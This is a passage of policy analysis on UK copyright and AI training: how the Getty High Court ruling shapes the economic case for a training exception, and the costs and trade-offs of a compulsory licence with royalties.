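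### How the Getty ruling affects the economic case

A British rights holder who offers licences for AI training in the UK is competing with the option of training in the United States without paying. The High Court's ruling made that option safer for developers by largely removing the risk of a UK copyright claim over imported models.

Developers that can already train abroad without paying have little reason to move to the UK, which weakens the claim that an exception would attract investment. It also weakens the claim that an exception would reduce creators' income, because rights holders have little licence income to lose on works that anyone can download and use for training abroad. Both claims would be much stronger if American courts started to require licences.

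| Effect of a UK exception | If training abroad stays free | If other countries require licences |
|---|---|---|
| On where developers train | Large developers have little reason to move | The UK becomes a cheaper place to train |
| On creators' income | Small loss on works that are free to view online | Potentially large loss, because developers can avoid foreign licence fees by training in the UK |

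A copyright exception would therefore increase AI investment most when it would also cost creators the most income. Ministers cannot reasonably promise both a large increase in AI training and very small losses for creators.

If American courts require licences, British authors could earn money from training in the United States even if Parliament does nothing. A UK exception would then let developers avoid paying them by training in the UK instead. When a British developer avoids paying a British publisher, the money stays in the country. But the UK government expects most of the savings on licence fees from a broad exception to go to overseas companies, so the UK as a whole could lose income.

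The exception would have less effect on archives and subscription services, because developers would still need lawful access. But if developers could use millions of ordinary photographs for free, they might pay less for similar pictures in a private collection. Specialist material that is hard to replace would keep more of its value.

Keeping the present law would not protect creators from losing commissions to AI, because an illustrator in Leeds can lose work to a model trained in Virginia whether or not Parliament creates an exception. The government considers the effect of UK copyright law on this competition highly uncertain, and probably limited under options 2 and 3.

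If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument, developers whose models people download in the UK might have to buy licences. Licence income could still rise less than rights holders hope, because the ruling would probably not cover models hosted abroad.

### Payment without individual permission

Parliament could allow training but require developers to pay for it, as in the Indian proposal of December 2025. Rights holders would receive royalties but could not refuse the use of their work. This is usually called a statutory or compulsory licence.

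Biga objects to requiring permission mainly because it gives too many people a veto, so a valuable resource goes to waste. A compulsory licence would remove those vetoes and still pay creators, including those whom developers are never likely to contact. Developers could also budget for a known charge. Martens (2025), in *Using data as a production factor*, favours broadening the EU's text and data mining exception, but accepts that a fair balance may mean sharing some of the gains with those who originally collected the data.

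Technology companies have other objections. Biga argues that compulsory fees at this early stage could damage the AI industry and eventually leave creators with nothing. This seems exaggerated for a small charge on commercial revenue, which would rise and fall with a company's sales. The argument is stronger against a large fixed fee that a start-up would have to pay before it had customers. Thelle and colleagues prefer to let voluntary deals develop, but those deals have so far done little for individual creators.

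A compulsory licence would take away the control that many creators want and weaken the position of rights holders who can already negotiate. HarperCollins could hardly ask for $2,500 a book if the law let every developer use the same books for a few pounds.

Setting and sharing the royalty would be difficult. If the UK charged 2% on, say, £5 billion of annual AI revenue, it would raise £100 million a year. Divided equally among the 2.4 million people who work in the creative industries, that is about £42 each, and foreign rights holders would expect a share too. An agency could instead pay more for works that developers used more often, but it would need detailed records of the training data, and famous authors and large publishers would probably receive most of the money.

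The High Court's ruling also affects what Parliament should charge for. If developers had to pay only when they copied works in the UK, they could avoid the royalty by training in the US. A charge on revenue from UK customers would apply wherever the training took place, so it would cover imported models and online services. It would work more like a tax than a copyright licence, and it would have to be low enough that developers did not withdraw their models from the UK. A lower charge would also do less for an illustrator who has lost commissions to AI.
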